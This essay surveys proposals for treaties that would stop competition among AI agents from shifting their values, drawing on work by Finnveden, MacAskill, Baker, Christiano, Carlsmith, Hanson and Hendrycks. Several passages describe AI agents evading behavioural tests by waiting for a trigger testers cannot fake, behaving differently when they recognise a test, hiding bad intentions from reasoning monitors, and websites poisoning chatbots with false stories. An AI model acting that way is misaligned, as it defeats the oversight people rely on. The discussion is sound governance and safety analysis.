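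The drafts aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it would be unfair to call this a flaw. One clause comes closer to addressing values by letting the treaty's technical body pause a monitored run if it sees worrying behaviour. But the clause covers only newly trained models in the middle range, and it requires someone to test them.

The parties could extend such a treaty by charging for chip-hours, with a higher price for some types of agent. Scher and colleagues already want every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility, where the parties could collect the charge. They warn, however, that detecting the training of a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Agents that ran well on 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) or fewer could also avoid the charge, and their copies could inherit this escape. Past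 treaties have sometimes pushed competition into qualities they did not count, and selection among agents could do the same without anybody planning it.

Governments are far from adopting a scheme like this. The United States and nine partners agreed in November 2026 to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), but a planned channel for Washington and Beijing to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib argues that China will not accept limits that keep it permanently in second place. Whichever country had the most of the fastest-growing agents could resist a tax on them in the same way.

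The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* describes a call by 22 political leaders for the United Nations to consider a body that would verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds of ability. Those thresholds would be closer to what Scher and colleagues wanted to limit in the first place. But they would still measure what AI systems can do, and two agents with the same abilities may have very different values.

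## The view that a treaty can check values directly once minds can be inspected

If inspectors could read an agent's goals, a treaty would not have to rely on a proxy such as computing power. Anyone who holds the files that define an AI system can copy it, put the copy through a thousand simulated crises and record what happens inside it each time. They can also restore the system to an earlier state, and so compare an agent that has worked for ten years with the same agent on its first day. A government can question a rival's generals about their intentions, but nobody has ever been able to inspect people in this way.

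Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, examine how far these advantages might go. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution with AGI could pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years. They are writing about the fate of civilisation, and they worry, among other things, that somebody might make bad values permanent. A treaty against drift has a smaller aim but would need many of the same methods.

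### How to preserve a set of values

An institution first has to store its values in enough detail. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about moral problems that new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. A treaty's negotiators could spend months explaining to an AI what they meant by each clause and how they would apply it to odd cases, then save a copy. If a dispute arose fifty years later, officials could start the copy and ask it how the negotiators would have applied the clause.

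Stored data can decay, but digital error correction almost eliminates this problem. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each bit, each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, and the computer goes by the majority. It will get the bit wrong about once in 3,400 times, or about once in 100,000 times with five copies. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30 in this example, so even enormous computations need only modestly more hardware per step. Copies in the same building may not fail independently, because a fire could destroy them all, so the institution would also keep copies in many parts of the world.

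### Why learning can still change an agent's goals

Error correction ensures that computers store data accurately and run programs correctly. It does not prevent a correctly running program from changing an agent's goals, and an agent that works in the real world has to keep learning.

Designers might be able to keep an agent's goals apart from the rest of its thinking, for example by scoring outcomes with a formula that learning never alters. But human values seem to consist of many overlapping habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI values are similar, Finnveden and colleagues see no way to be confident that new experience would never shift them. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. An agent that has to serve "its customers" may end up with a different goal once most of its customers are other AIs, though the wording is the same.

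Majority voting protects against this sort of change only when the change is random. If some experience gives each copy of an agent an independent 10% chance of reaching a corrupted verdict, a vote among three copies goes wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote among 101 copies almost never does. But if each copy's chance is 60%, adding copies makes the result worse, because the vote goes wrong about 65% of the time with three copies and about 98% of the time with 101.

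Finnveden and colleagues therefore add several other safeguards. The institution could reset agents to a tested state after each task. For tasks that take too long for that, copies that had learned less would supervise the agents. In research, for example, one copy might think about a problem for months, while another that had spent much less time on it would have to approve every new design.

For important decisions, officials could start several fresh copies of the original AI and give each the same evidence in a different order. If the verdict depends on the order, something has probably gone wrong. Officials could also give a fresh copy an accurate summary of what an experienced agent now wants. If the copy concludes that the agent has broken a rule the copy never wanted anyone to break, the agent has probably drifted.

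Behavioural tests would put agents into simulated situations, especially ones where bad behaviour would do great harm. Testers at least as capable as the agent should be able to spot any clue that would reveal the test. But the agent could still wait, before behaving badly, for a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to compute.

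Transparency tools, which read an agent's internal computations, would be most useful here. They might show that an agent was trying to work out whether it was being tested, or even let testers make it believe that it wasn't. A supervisor could also monitor only selected parts of an agent's thinking, and so notice that its goals had changed without being exposed to the argument that changed them. That matters because the same argument might change the supervisor's goals too.

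Finnveden and colleagues think the case that information can be preserved is solid, but they are somewhat less certain that drift can be prevented. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They also don't claim that the necessary tools exist. They mention that a team at OpenAI needed a lot of work to understand one small part of a neural network, and they hope that many AIs could eventually understand a whole network.

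As a last resort, a very cautious institution could keep its agents away from troubling ideas, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. Some of these methods would also be seriously wrong if AI systems have interests of their own, because the institution would routinely reset and deceive them.

### What changes when there are rivals

The main objection to using these methods in a treaty is that the argument assumes a dominant institution with no military or economic equal. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such an institution's AIs would not have to compete with unaligned ones, because the institution could ban those. It could therefore use very inefficient safeguards. Such an institution is close to Bostrom's singleton. Rivals in a treaty could not assume they had the same freedom.

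The storage methods would still work well among rivals. If every party kept a copy of the original AI, no party could alter it without the others noticing. Each power could also reset, supervise and test its own agents, but the resources this required would slow its growth. Like the self-restraining power in Bostrom's argument, it would fall behind rivals that went without these safeguards.

Other steps depend more on dominance. A dominant institution could make sure that its testers were at least as capable as the agents they tested, if necessary by refusing to improve its AI. A country in a treaty might have to test a rival's agents that were more capable than any of its own. It could not reset foreign agents that failed the test, and if it stopped research that seemed likely to cause drift, its rival could continue.

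A treaty could remove the competitive disadvantage of safeguards among its members by requiring all of them to adopt the same ones. Powers outside the treaty would remain a problem, and each member would need proof that the others were running the safeguards.

The powers could also create a dominant institution together. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They speculate that governments with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. This might solve the commitment problem that Assadi takes from Fearon, because a country that grew stronger could no longer simply demand new terms. But governments would have to trust the design before handing over the weapons,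 and the result would probably count as a singleton.

### Treaties that AIs enforce

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes an arrangement that would leave the powers separate. MacAskill begins with a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue its enforcement. It builds its military and police AIs to obey the constitution, stop violations and consult this AGI when the meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and regularly reloads the original to check whether later versions have changed. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

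Two countries could do much the same with a treaty. They would also need a way to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot in both countries was aligned with it. MacAskill thinks this would be possible, at least in principle, if researchers learned to understand an AGI's parameters clearly. Both sides might want such a treaty, which would not have to be permanent, because it could spare them the damage of war or economic conflict.

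The proposal depends heavily on a future understanding of AI minds. A flaw in the checking method could affect every robot at once, whereas a few hidden robots loyal to one government might not matter much.

It also covers only the agents that use force, while much of the selection might take place among commercial agents. Enforcement AIs could police commercial agents too if the treaty included a rule about those agents' values and a way to detect violations. Without such a rule, the enforcers might stay loyal to the treaty while the values of agents in the rest of the economy drifted.

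If such a treaty succeeded, it could entrench the values it protects. MacAskill worries that people who can choose the values of new minds will entrench the moral views of their own time. Moral progress may depend partly on new generations not simply inheriting the views of the old. He also describes how a government that secured its power for ten years could use the time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. A treaty meant as a temporary safeguard could become permanent in the same way. The parties might reduce this risk by agreeing on procedures for changing the treaty's standard, but any such procedure could also allow values to drift.

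### How to prove which model is running

Inspectors checking values under a treaty would have to establish which models, data and code a country was using, and then run the agreed tests on them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues treat these two steps as the common core of checking many possible rules, from safety tests to limits on military AI. Good tests would be of little use without the first step, because a country could submit a well-behaved model for inspection and run a different one, or conceal some models altogether.

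Testing the products companies sell to the public would not solve the problem, because it would miss agents in secret laboratories and government offices. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspectors' questions or internet addresses and send back answers from a better-behaved model.

One solution would use secure boot, a chip feature that allows only approved system software to start. That software could record which models and code the chip ran and sign the record with a secret key that the chip's owner could not read or replace. Each record could include a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code computed from its parameters. Changing even one parameter would almost certainly change the hash, so inspectors would see that the model in use was not the one they had tested.

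Recording a hash of a model's parameters would identify the model more reliably than any interview identifies a person's beliefs. But an agent's instructions, stored memories and tools also affect what it does, so the record would have to cover those too. An agent that learned by changing its parameters would have a new hash after every update. Inspectors would then have to repeat their tests each time or decide how much change to allow, and many small permitted changes could add up to drift.

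Small changes are also a problem because they may take very little computing. Baker and colleagues concentrate on computing that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. They note that inspectors might be able to verify a rule covering 90% of a leading model's training data but not one covering all of it, because the last part could take very little computing. Retraining an agent to be more acquisitive might take only 16 chips for a week, less than a thousandth of the computing that 2,000 chips can do in two months.

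As a possible remedy, they suggest that chips might keep advanced models encrypted and pass them only to other chips with the same safeguards, which could make even small uses visible. The hardware would have to be unusually secure, and current versions probably are not.

### Inspection and secrecy

Countries may refuse inspection even when they intend to comply, because inspectors can learn things that help a rival. Baker and colleagues, citing Coe and Vaynman, observe that verification methods have historically had to avoid leaks that seriously endanger security. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on agents that would obey treaties, says this trade-off between inspection and security has undercut the prospects for several arms control agreements.

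Extending the deterrence example shows how the trade-off can rule out a treaty that both sides want. In that example, inspectors needed more than a 20% chance of detecting a breach. Suppose their chance of detection equals the share of a country's AI work they see, so they must see just over 20% of it. Suppose also that the treaty is worth 20 to each country before counting leaked secrets. If full access would leak secrets worth 60 and partial access leaks a proportional amount, the necessary inspections leak secrets worth about 12, and the treaty is worthwhile. If full access would leak secrets worth 120, the inspections leak secrets worth about 24, and both countries are better off without a treaty.

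AI may be a hard case for inspection because a country that stole a model's parameters could run the model. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, but that information did not give either country the other's weapons.

Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors need not see the secrets. Several chip designers have introduced or announced a hardware feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties give encrypted data to a program that both can examine beforehand. The inspected country supplies its model and the inspectors supply their tests. The program runs the tests, and a digital signature shows that the results came from that program. The inspectors cannot read the model, and the inspected country cannot see the tests and prepare for them.

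The program might release only "pass" or "fail" for each test, which would greatly reduce how much a given amount of inspection leaks. Even 10,000 tests would reveal at most 10,000 bits, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, contains eight trillion.

The UK AI Security Institute has tried something similar in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. The pilot shows that a willing company and a friendly government can run confidential tests, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would withstand an attack by a hostile state with physical control of the chips.

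Testing values also raises a problem that confidentiality cannot fully remove, because the result may itself be a secret. A single yes-or-no result could reveal to a rival that a country's military agents would refuse to retaliate in certain circumstances. The parties could combine many tests into one verdict to hide the individual answers, but each side would still learn something from the treaty's standard about how the other's agents behave.

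### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* builds on a proposal by O'Keefe and others for AI agents that obey domestic law. A treaty-following agent would generally carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that violated a particular treaty. Inspectors would then need to verify only this disposition, rather than everything the agent valued.

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in writing before it accepts a goal or acts on one. It looks for clauses that the action might breach and considers how to interpret them. If the text is unclear, it may consult related law or the rulings of a body set up by the treaty. It then estimates the chance of a breach and refuses if it exceeds an agreed level. Since a full legal analysis of every action would take too many resources, agents might rely on quick judgements in ordinary cases and reserve the analysis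 for doubtful ones.

This proposal would move the restraint from the state into its AI agents, which would refuse an official's order to breach the treaty. Human staff sometimes provide this protection already, because they have consciences, fear prosecution or talk to journalists. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that agents loyal only to their government would lack these restraints, and cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

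The state still has to choose between installing agents that honestly follow the treaty and agents that only seem to, and the deterrence condition would apply to that choice. Inspectors would have to tell the two kinds apart, even though AI systems sometimes change their behaviour strategically when they recognise a test. The parties would also need continuing proof that each side's agents were running with the agreed instructions.

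The agents' written reasoning may be less helpful than it appears. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models could describe the correct method for finding such rules. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached their answers, they found that the models had made a general search that drew on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. Other experiments have found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them.

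*Treaty-Following AI* considers a more modest standard, under which the parties would test the agents until both sides accepted the agents' conclusions, without requiring the agents to reason like lawyers. Such testing might be enough for familiar cases, but it offers less assurance about a crisis that nobody thought to simulate.

The law itself creates loopholes. An agent might reason that the treaty binds only states and so does not apply to it. The parties could close this loophole by naming the agents in the text and accepting responsibility for what they do. Clauses with several defensible readings are a harder problem, because each government will want agents that prefer the readings that favour it, and someone would have to decide which reading counts.

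Outsiders could also corrupt the sources that agents consult. The article describes a network of pro-Russian websites that published up to 10,000 items a day, apparently to influence language models. In tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. False accounts of how states applied a treaty could mislead its agents in the same way. Restricting the agents to authenticated records would reduce this risk.

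The article mainly discusses agents that states deploy, though it suggests that a treaty could require similar rules for private ones. Even if all agents followed the treaty, their values could still drift in ways that broke no clause, and selection might also weaken their obedience. An agent that refuses a profitable but legally doubtful job earns less than one that finds a reading of the treaty that allows it, so companies that copied their highest earners would gradually end up with agents that read the treaty loosely.

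## The view that limits on acts are enough

A treaty that forbade only aggression and theft would not have to tax competitors or inspect minds. Two arguments support such a treaty. The first is that competition need not change agents' values, because agents with very different aims will compete in much the same way. The second is that values may well change, but the change is harmless or preventing it would do more harm. Someone can reject the first argument and still accept the second.

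### Why agents with different aims might compete alike

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the first argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). One agent might want to fill the universe with happy people and another to fill it with copies of itself. If the first spent everything on happiness now, the second would expand unopposed. The first would do better to save, acquire resources and defend them, as its rival does, and spend them later. If both follow this plan, they multiply at the same rate, so the covariance between aims and fitness in the Price equation is zero and selection cannot favour either aim.

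Evolution has not worked like this so far, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so they multiplied only if they had drives that led them to reproduce. Parents also pass on their values very imperfectly. So do charitable foundations, because they can grow only by hiring, and their staff slowly shift them towards the values of whoever is available to hire. Machines that planned far ahead and copied their aims exactly would have neither problem.

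Selection would still favour patience. If two investors each earn 5% a year, and one spends 3% of her wealth while the other spends 1%, their holdings grow at about 2% and 4%, and the patient investor eventually owns nearly all the wealth. Christiano therefore expects concern for the long run to gain influence over concern for one's own near future. He welcomes this because he thinks people's wishes for the distant future are mostly generous. He guesses that a world run on those wishes would be perhaps ten times worse, by his own standards, than one run on his values, but probably not a thousand times worse. Yet this shift is value drift, because it would be a lasting change that earlier generations did not choose. Even if the argument works, it protects only people's long-term aims, and they now care about many other things.

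A commenter on the essay objected that agents with stable, far-sighted values might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run, and could probably win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. A treaty against aggression would be meant to prevent such an act.

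### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later made the idea more precise. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) claims that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those people want it to have. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that she is at no disadvantage because she could use any winning strategy her opponent has.

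Suppose unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% in 99 groups, each with as much as the AIs have. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AIs can, then by symmetry all hundred parties should expect equal shares of the future, so people together should expect to keep 99% of it. Christiano credits this step to Jessica Taylor.

Strategies for making money are the easiest to copy. An AI that works for people can make the same investments as one that doesn't and pay the profits into a different account. Other strategies work better for larger groups. An agent that cooperates mainly with those who share its values gains more when there are many of them, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the other way around.

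People themselves would not have to keep up with machines. In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI technology is mature, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. People might direct AI labour in the same way, even if nobody had an economic reason to hire a human.

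Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not learn to build AIs that want what their builders want. If every very capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Some of the other failures involve acts that a treaty could forbid. An AI that did not need a living planet could threaten people with an engineered plague, and people could not make an equivalent threat. A group with 1% of the world's resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it received half. A ban on such threats would have to stop anyone from acquiring the means to carry them out, because a penalty would do little to deter someone prepared to destroy the world.

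But AIs may gain influence without any act that a treaty forbids. A simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might be easier to spread than subtler values. AIs with explicit goals might also reach compromises with one another faster than people who are still working out what they want. People also need their resources for other things. If AIs held 1% of resources and put all of it into influencing the future, while people put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AIs would have about 9% of the total influence.

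Christiano regards this last problem as a one-time advantage that the majority could reverse, for example by taxing savers. He also points out that a majority need not copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. These replies are sensible, but they go beyond limits on acts. Saving is lawful, and taxing it would be an attempt to change the fitness function.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai doubts that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. He argues that if an AI follows its users' mistaken instructions, rivals that make fewer mistakes will beat it. Christiano answers that such an AI would do what its users would want on reflection, which includes gaining influence and staying in control of it. Wei Dai finds this unclear, with some reason, since people might change their minds about a great deal if they reflected.

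### What secure property would protect

An agent gains nothing from copying a rival's strategy, even perfectly, if the rival can take the proceeds. A *defensive advantage* is a state of technology in which holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them. Assadi counts a strong defensive advantage among the three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. Where technology doesn't provide one, a treaty might, if its members promised to defend any victim of aggression or theft.

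A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space will favour defenders at about 80%. Distances are so great that whoever arrives first can protect a star system with a small part of its resources, while an attacker has to transport far more. On this estimate, doing nothing about power-hungry agents would lose only about 20% of the future's value. The commenter has some doubts, because the most efficient large structures might be easy targets if they could not dodge, and an attacker might be able to set off destructive chain reactions. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about warfare in space, and it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have for a figure like 80%.

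A holder's share of total wealth can shrink even when property is secure. Suppose two holdings start at 100, and one grows at 2% a year and the other at 4%. After 100 years they are worth about 724 and 5,050, and the slower-growing holding has fallen from 50% of the total to 12.5%. After 200 years they are worth about 5,250 and 255,000, and the slower-growing holding is 2% of the total. This happens without any theft, so an inspector looking for breaches would find none.

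The slower holder is 52 times richer than when it started and in no danger of extinction, but its share is heading towards zero, so it has been outcompeted in only one of Bostrom's two senses. This matters little to a community that only wants to live well by its own standards, but someone who cares how the world's resources as a whole are used has lost control of 98% of them. That loss is real only to the extent that the faster holder took resources the slower one would eventually have used, rather than creating new wealth.

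A shrinking share can also threaten survival. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win, the slower holder in this example is safe for about 119 years, or about 237 years if the attacker needs a hundred times as much. Slower holders could pool their defences under a treaty, but a pact whose members all grow at 2% will fall behind in the same way. A fixed defensive advantage therefore only delays the danger, unless no amount of resources can overcome it.

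Bostrom suggests that less efficient agents could also survive by forming alliances, which plants competing for the same ground cannot do. A war over resources would probably not set all the eudaemonic agents against all the others, and some of them might negotiate a place in the winning coalition. If mind-scanning let members prove that their commitments were permanent, these agents would be safe for good. Bostrom considers this a wasteful and risky detour, and he regards the victorious alliance as a kind of singleton.

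A rule against theft would also not apply to resources that nobody owns yet. Carlsmith imagines an agent that burns most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. This can make sense in a race, because even a small lead can let the first to arrive claim the whole galaxy. If two fleets set out together and the slower needs a million years to arrive, a fleet that is 1% faster gets there about 9,900 years earlier. An agent that wanted galaxies in order to do something with them could copy this strategy only by destroying much of what it was racing for. The advantage would matter less if both fleets could travel close to the speed of light, or if they set off in different directions.

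### What an agreement can and cannot cure

Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave every competitor worse off from contests in which good values are at an inherent disadvantage. He thinks writers on the subject often confuse the two, although the remedies are different.

Suppose two powers want galaxies to build things in, and each will get 50 whether both race or both go slowly. If they race, each burns 20 galaxies as fuel and has 30 left. Both would rather keep all 50, so both want an agreement to go slowly, and their only difficulty is trusting each other. Arms races often have the same structure. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about these cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to verify.

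If one of the powers were instead an agent that wants only to consume galaxies, it would gain nothing from the agreement. It would count burning them as success, so it would get 50 either way. An agent like this has *power-maximising values*, meaning it prizes growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith calls these agents "locusts", though during the discussion he regretted using a word that suggests pests. Such agents would not want arms control either, because they like weapons.

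The other power could still offer a bribe. If it gave up five of its galaxies for a slower pace, it would keep 45, which is better than 30, and the power-maximiser would have 55 to consume instead of 50. This might work if the power-maximiser didn't mind the delay. But the bribe would give a larger share of the universe to the agent whose growth was the problem.

A treaty that limits acts would help with some of Carlsmith's other examples of disadvantage more than with others. Agents with moral scruples may lose to rivals that lie, cheat and steal, and such a treaty would help them a lot by holding everyone to some of the same rules. Agents that have to protect fragile human beings have a weakness that others lack, and a ban on attacking people would partly make up for it.

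A treaty that limits only acts would do less if the most competitive way to run a society involved suffering or tyranny. Carlsmith cautions against taking much comfort from the success of liberal democracies, because a hundred years of data is a small sample of all possible political systems. A state that exploited its own workers, human or artificial, would not break a rule against aggression or theft, and neither would an agent that spent less time thinking about whether its plans were right.

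The strongest counterexample to the first argument is an agent that doesn't care about value drift. It saves the resources that others use to make sure their successors share their aims. A power that maintains such safeguards then falls behind, like the slower of the two holdings above. Strategy-stealing assumes that agents can preserve their values and still keep up, which is true only if preserving them takes few resources.

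In the discussion after the talk, one questioner suggested tolerating all values except power-maximising ones. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be much smaller if only a narrow range of values caused it, though he would want to check the other disadvantages one by one. Another questioner said that the world would have to deal with half-locusts long before any full ones. Carlsmith thinks competition gradually pushes agents in that direction, as they come to value for its own sake what was once only useful to them. A treaty would have to draw a line somewhere along that path, and agents' acts alone would not show who had crossed it.

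The best reply came from a questioner who noted that these disadvantages can fall on either side, since agents with bad values may also have scruples or vulnerable dependants. Carlsmith conceded that his method was slightly unfair because he could choose the most threatening rival from all possible value systems, and real competition might never produce that rival. He also doubted that agents have a single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Still, he worried that pursuing good ends effectively might require a ruthlessness that good agents would reject, whoever their rivals were.

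### Whether changed values would be a loss

The second argument is independent of the first and comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks people treat AIs as more alien than they need to. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes part of the fear of AI to prejudice and part to a fear of change. Commenting on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) argued that when change speeds up and lives do not get shorter, each person sees more change in a lifetime, and older generations then dislike the values of younger and more powerful ones. On this account, drift among AI agents is a faster version of something that has happened to every generation.

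In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports that someone called Katja told Hanson she worries about AIs that just want to make a profit, and Hanson answered that people already want to make a profit. They do, but most people also want other things, and the worry is about agents that want only profit. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* draws the opposite lesson from Hanson's comparison, arguing that earlier humans did not endorse later changes in human values either, so perhaps people should worry about both human and AI drift. The commenter adds that AI makes the matter urgent because it makes all change faster.

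Christiano takes a position between the two. Ordinary drift between human generations worries him about a tenth as much as other kinds. His own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next, and he feels he should extend the same courtesy to his successors. He feels this much less strongly about changes with strange causes. If somebody used a brute-force computer search to find an argument that could convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe, he would not conclude that their new opinion was probably fine.

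This suggests that how values change matters as well as how far. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. The essay argues that this would be much better than locking in current values. That is a good argument against freezing values, but it gives little support to letting competition change them, because the agents that multiply fastest may not be the ones that respond to good arguments.

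### Whether preventing change would be worse

Hanson's objection to control is stronger than his defence of change. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, he says that values could stop changing if one power took over the world and imposed its values permanently, or if competition gradually made the fittest values the most common. MacAskill fears both, and proposes limits on competition between countries, perhaps including laws to stop any one of them from becoming too populous. He also wants humanity to debate what a good society would be for a long time, possibly many centuries, before doing anything irreversible.

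Hanson guesses that bodies strong enough to enforce these controls would make values converge much faster than competition would. He suspects that many people favour such controls because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He accepts that MacAskill is less sure of current values than these people are, but thinks MacAskill overlooks the danger of the regulators.

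In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Hanson says he thinks values often drift in harmful directions when cultures stop competing, and he gives low fertility as an example. In the 1700s the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and poverty, war and famine eliminated habits that didn't work. Now there is nearly a single world culture, which is rich enough to survive its mistakes and tends to celebrate people who change it. By "drift" he means change that selection does not correct, which is almost the reverse of the drift that worries Bostrom. Hanson's remedy would be more competition between cultures. A treaty that set one standard for every power's agents would reduce that competition, and any error in the standard would affect all of them.

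But habits that survive poverty, war and famine are not necessarily good. Hanson also grants that competition may make values converge in the long run. In the example of the two holdings, 98% of the wealth ends up under one set of values after 200 years, without any central power. It is unclear whether a regulator would produce this result sooner, and Hanson offers only a guess.

Carlsmith shares many of Hanson's fears. He compares those who would control competition to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who call for such control tend to imagine their favourite version, but they might get a totalitarian one, or an incompetent one that keeps newcomers out, as guilds once did, and ends learning and experiment.

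He also thinks a world of power-maximisers might be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to be highly intelligent and keep learning to do things like build spaceships. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem. But he expects it would still have wars, and he thinks it could plausibly be terrible, so nobody should simply let it happen.

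### When competition might produce good values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic. In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he pointed out that plankton have lived under extreme competition for a very long time without one perfect plankton replacing the rest. When a species becomes very common, others gain an advantage by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. An organism also has limited energy, so it cannot be the best at everything.

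Millidge argues that human kindness also came from harsh competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and emotions such as anger help groups punish cheats. He would expect competing AIs to develop similar values if they had roughly equal power, chances to gain from trade, good communication, and memories of how others had behaved. Cheating would also have to remain possible, because many human values exist to prevent it. And the agents would have to be unable to calculate the best move in every case, so that they relied on general rules such as "do not steal".

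A standard example from game theory shows how much depends on such conditions. Two agents each earn 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and an agent that cheats a cooperator earns 5. After any cheating, neither cooperates again. If the chance of another round is always 60%, steady cooperation earns 7.5 on average and cheating at once earns 6.5. If the chance is 40%, cooperation earns 5 and cheating about 5.7. The two strategies earn the same at 50%.

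Millidge acknowledges that AIs may not meet his conditions. They might merge instead of trading, or calculate so well that they need no general rules. Coordination might also become so easy that power concentrates. A pharaoh could not conquer the world partly because his generals might turn on him, but an AI could send copies of itself instead, which could lead back to a singleton. A treaty on acts might help keep reputations and trade working, but it would not keep power roughly equal. In the earlier example, the holder whose wealth grows faster is about 49 times richer than the other after 200 years.

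Commenters on Millidge's talk raised a more basic doubt. An agent that cooperates because it benefits from doing so will stop when the chance of another round falls from 60% to 40%. One commenter wrote that only the cooperation of a friend, who would continue anyway, counts as real friendship, and that he cares whether it survives. Another could imagine a society of machines with trust, alliances and something like affection, but saw no reason to think that it would include humans, or even any machines able to enjoy it. Millidge mostly agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness, and has done so in human evolution, but does not do so systematically.

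A questioner at Carlsmith's talk made a similar case for markets, which reward people for giving others what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve those who can pay. Two unconscious agents, one wanting staples and the other paperclips, could trade efficiently and build many factories without anyone being better off.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable control over competition, at least competition involving power-maximising agents, despite the risks. Banning only those agents would leave far more room for change than a treaty that fixed everyone's values, and it might answer some of Hanson's worries about uniformity. But a power-maximiser that was still weak would have every reason to obey a treaty that limited only acts, and it would look like any other agent that saved its money and kept its promises until it was strong enough to break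 the treaty.

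## Does competition among AI systems select on their dispositions?

In the examples so far, agents with worse values multiply faster. If real agents don't, a treaty has much less to restrain. Values could still drift through retraining, but developers who disliked the result could undo it without falling behind competitors.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition probably does select on AI systems' dispositions. The premises of his paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, are that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Lions that kill a rival's cubs are selfish in this sense, because the mother is then readier to mate with them.

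AI development easily meets the conditions for selection. Companies adapt agents to different jobs, build new versions out of old ones and imitate whatever works for their competitors. To show why selfish agents might win, Hendrycks imagines that some companies instruct their agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs only not to get caught. The less constrained agents can do everything the others can, and they also profit from breaking the law when it would go unnoticed. He adds that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and so stop the selection, which leaves room for a treaty.

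But having more options does not guarantee an agent more copies. Customers may refuse to use one that breaks the law on their behalf, and its developer can delete it.

### Whether AI development resembles domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. On their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself in the wild. Engineers can also foresee some effects of a change and borrow freely from one another's systems, so AI development lacks the small blind steps and separate lines of descent typical of biological evolution.

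Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army might select the most lethal ones, much as breeders have produced fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich also concede that Hendrycks would be right about agents that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power.

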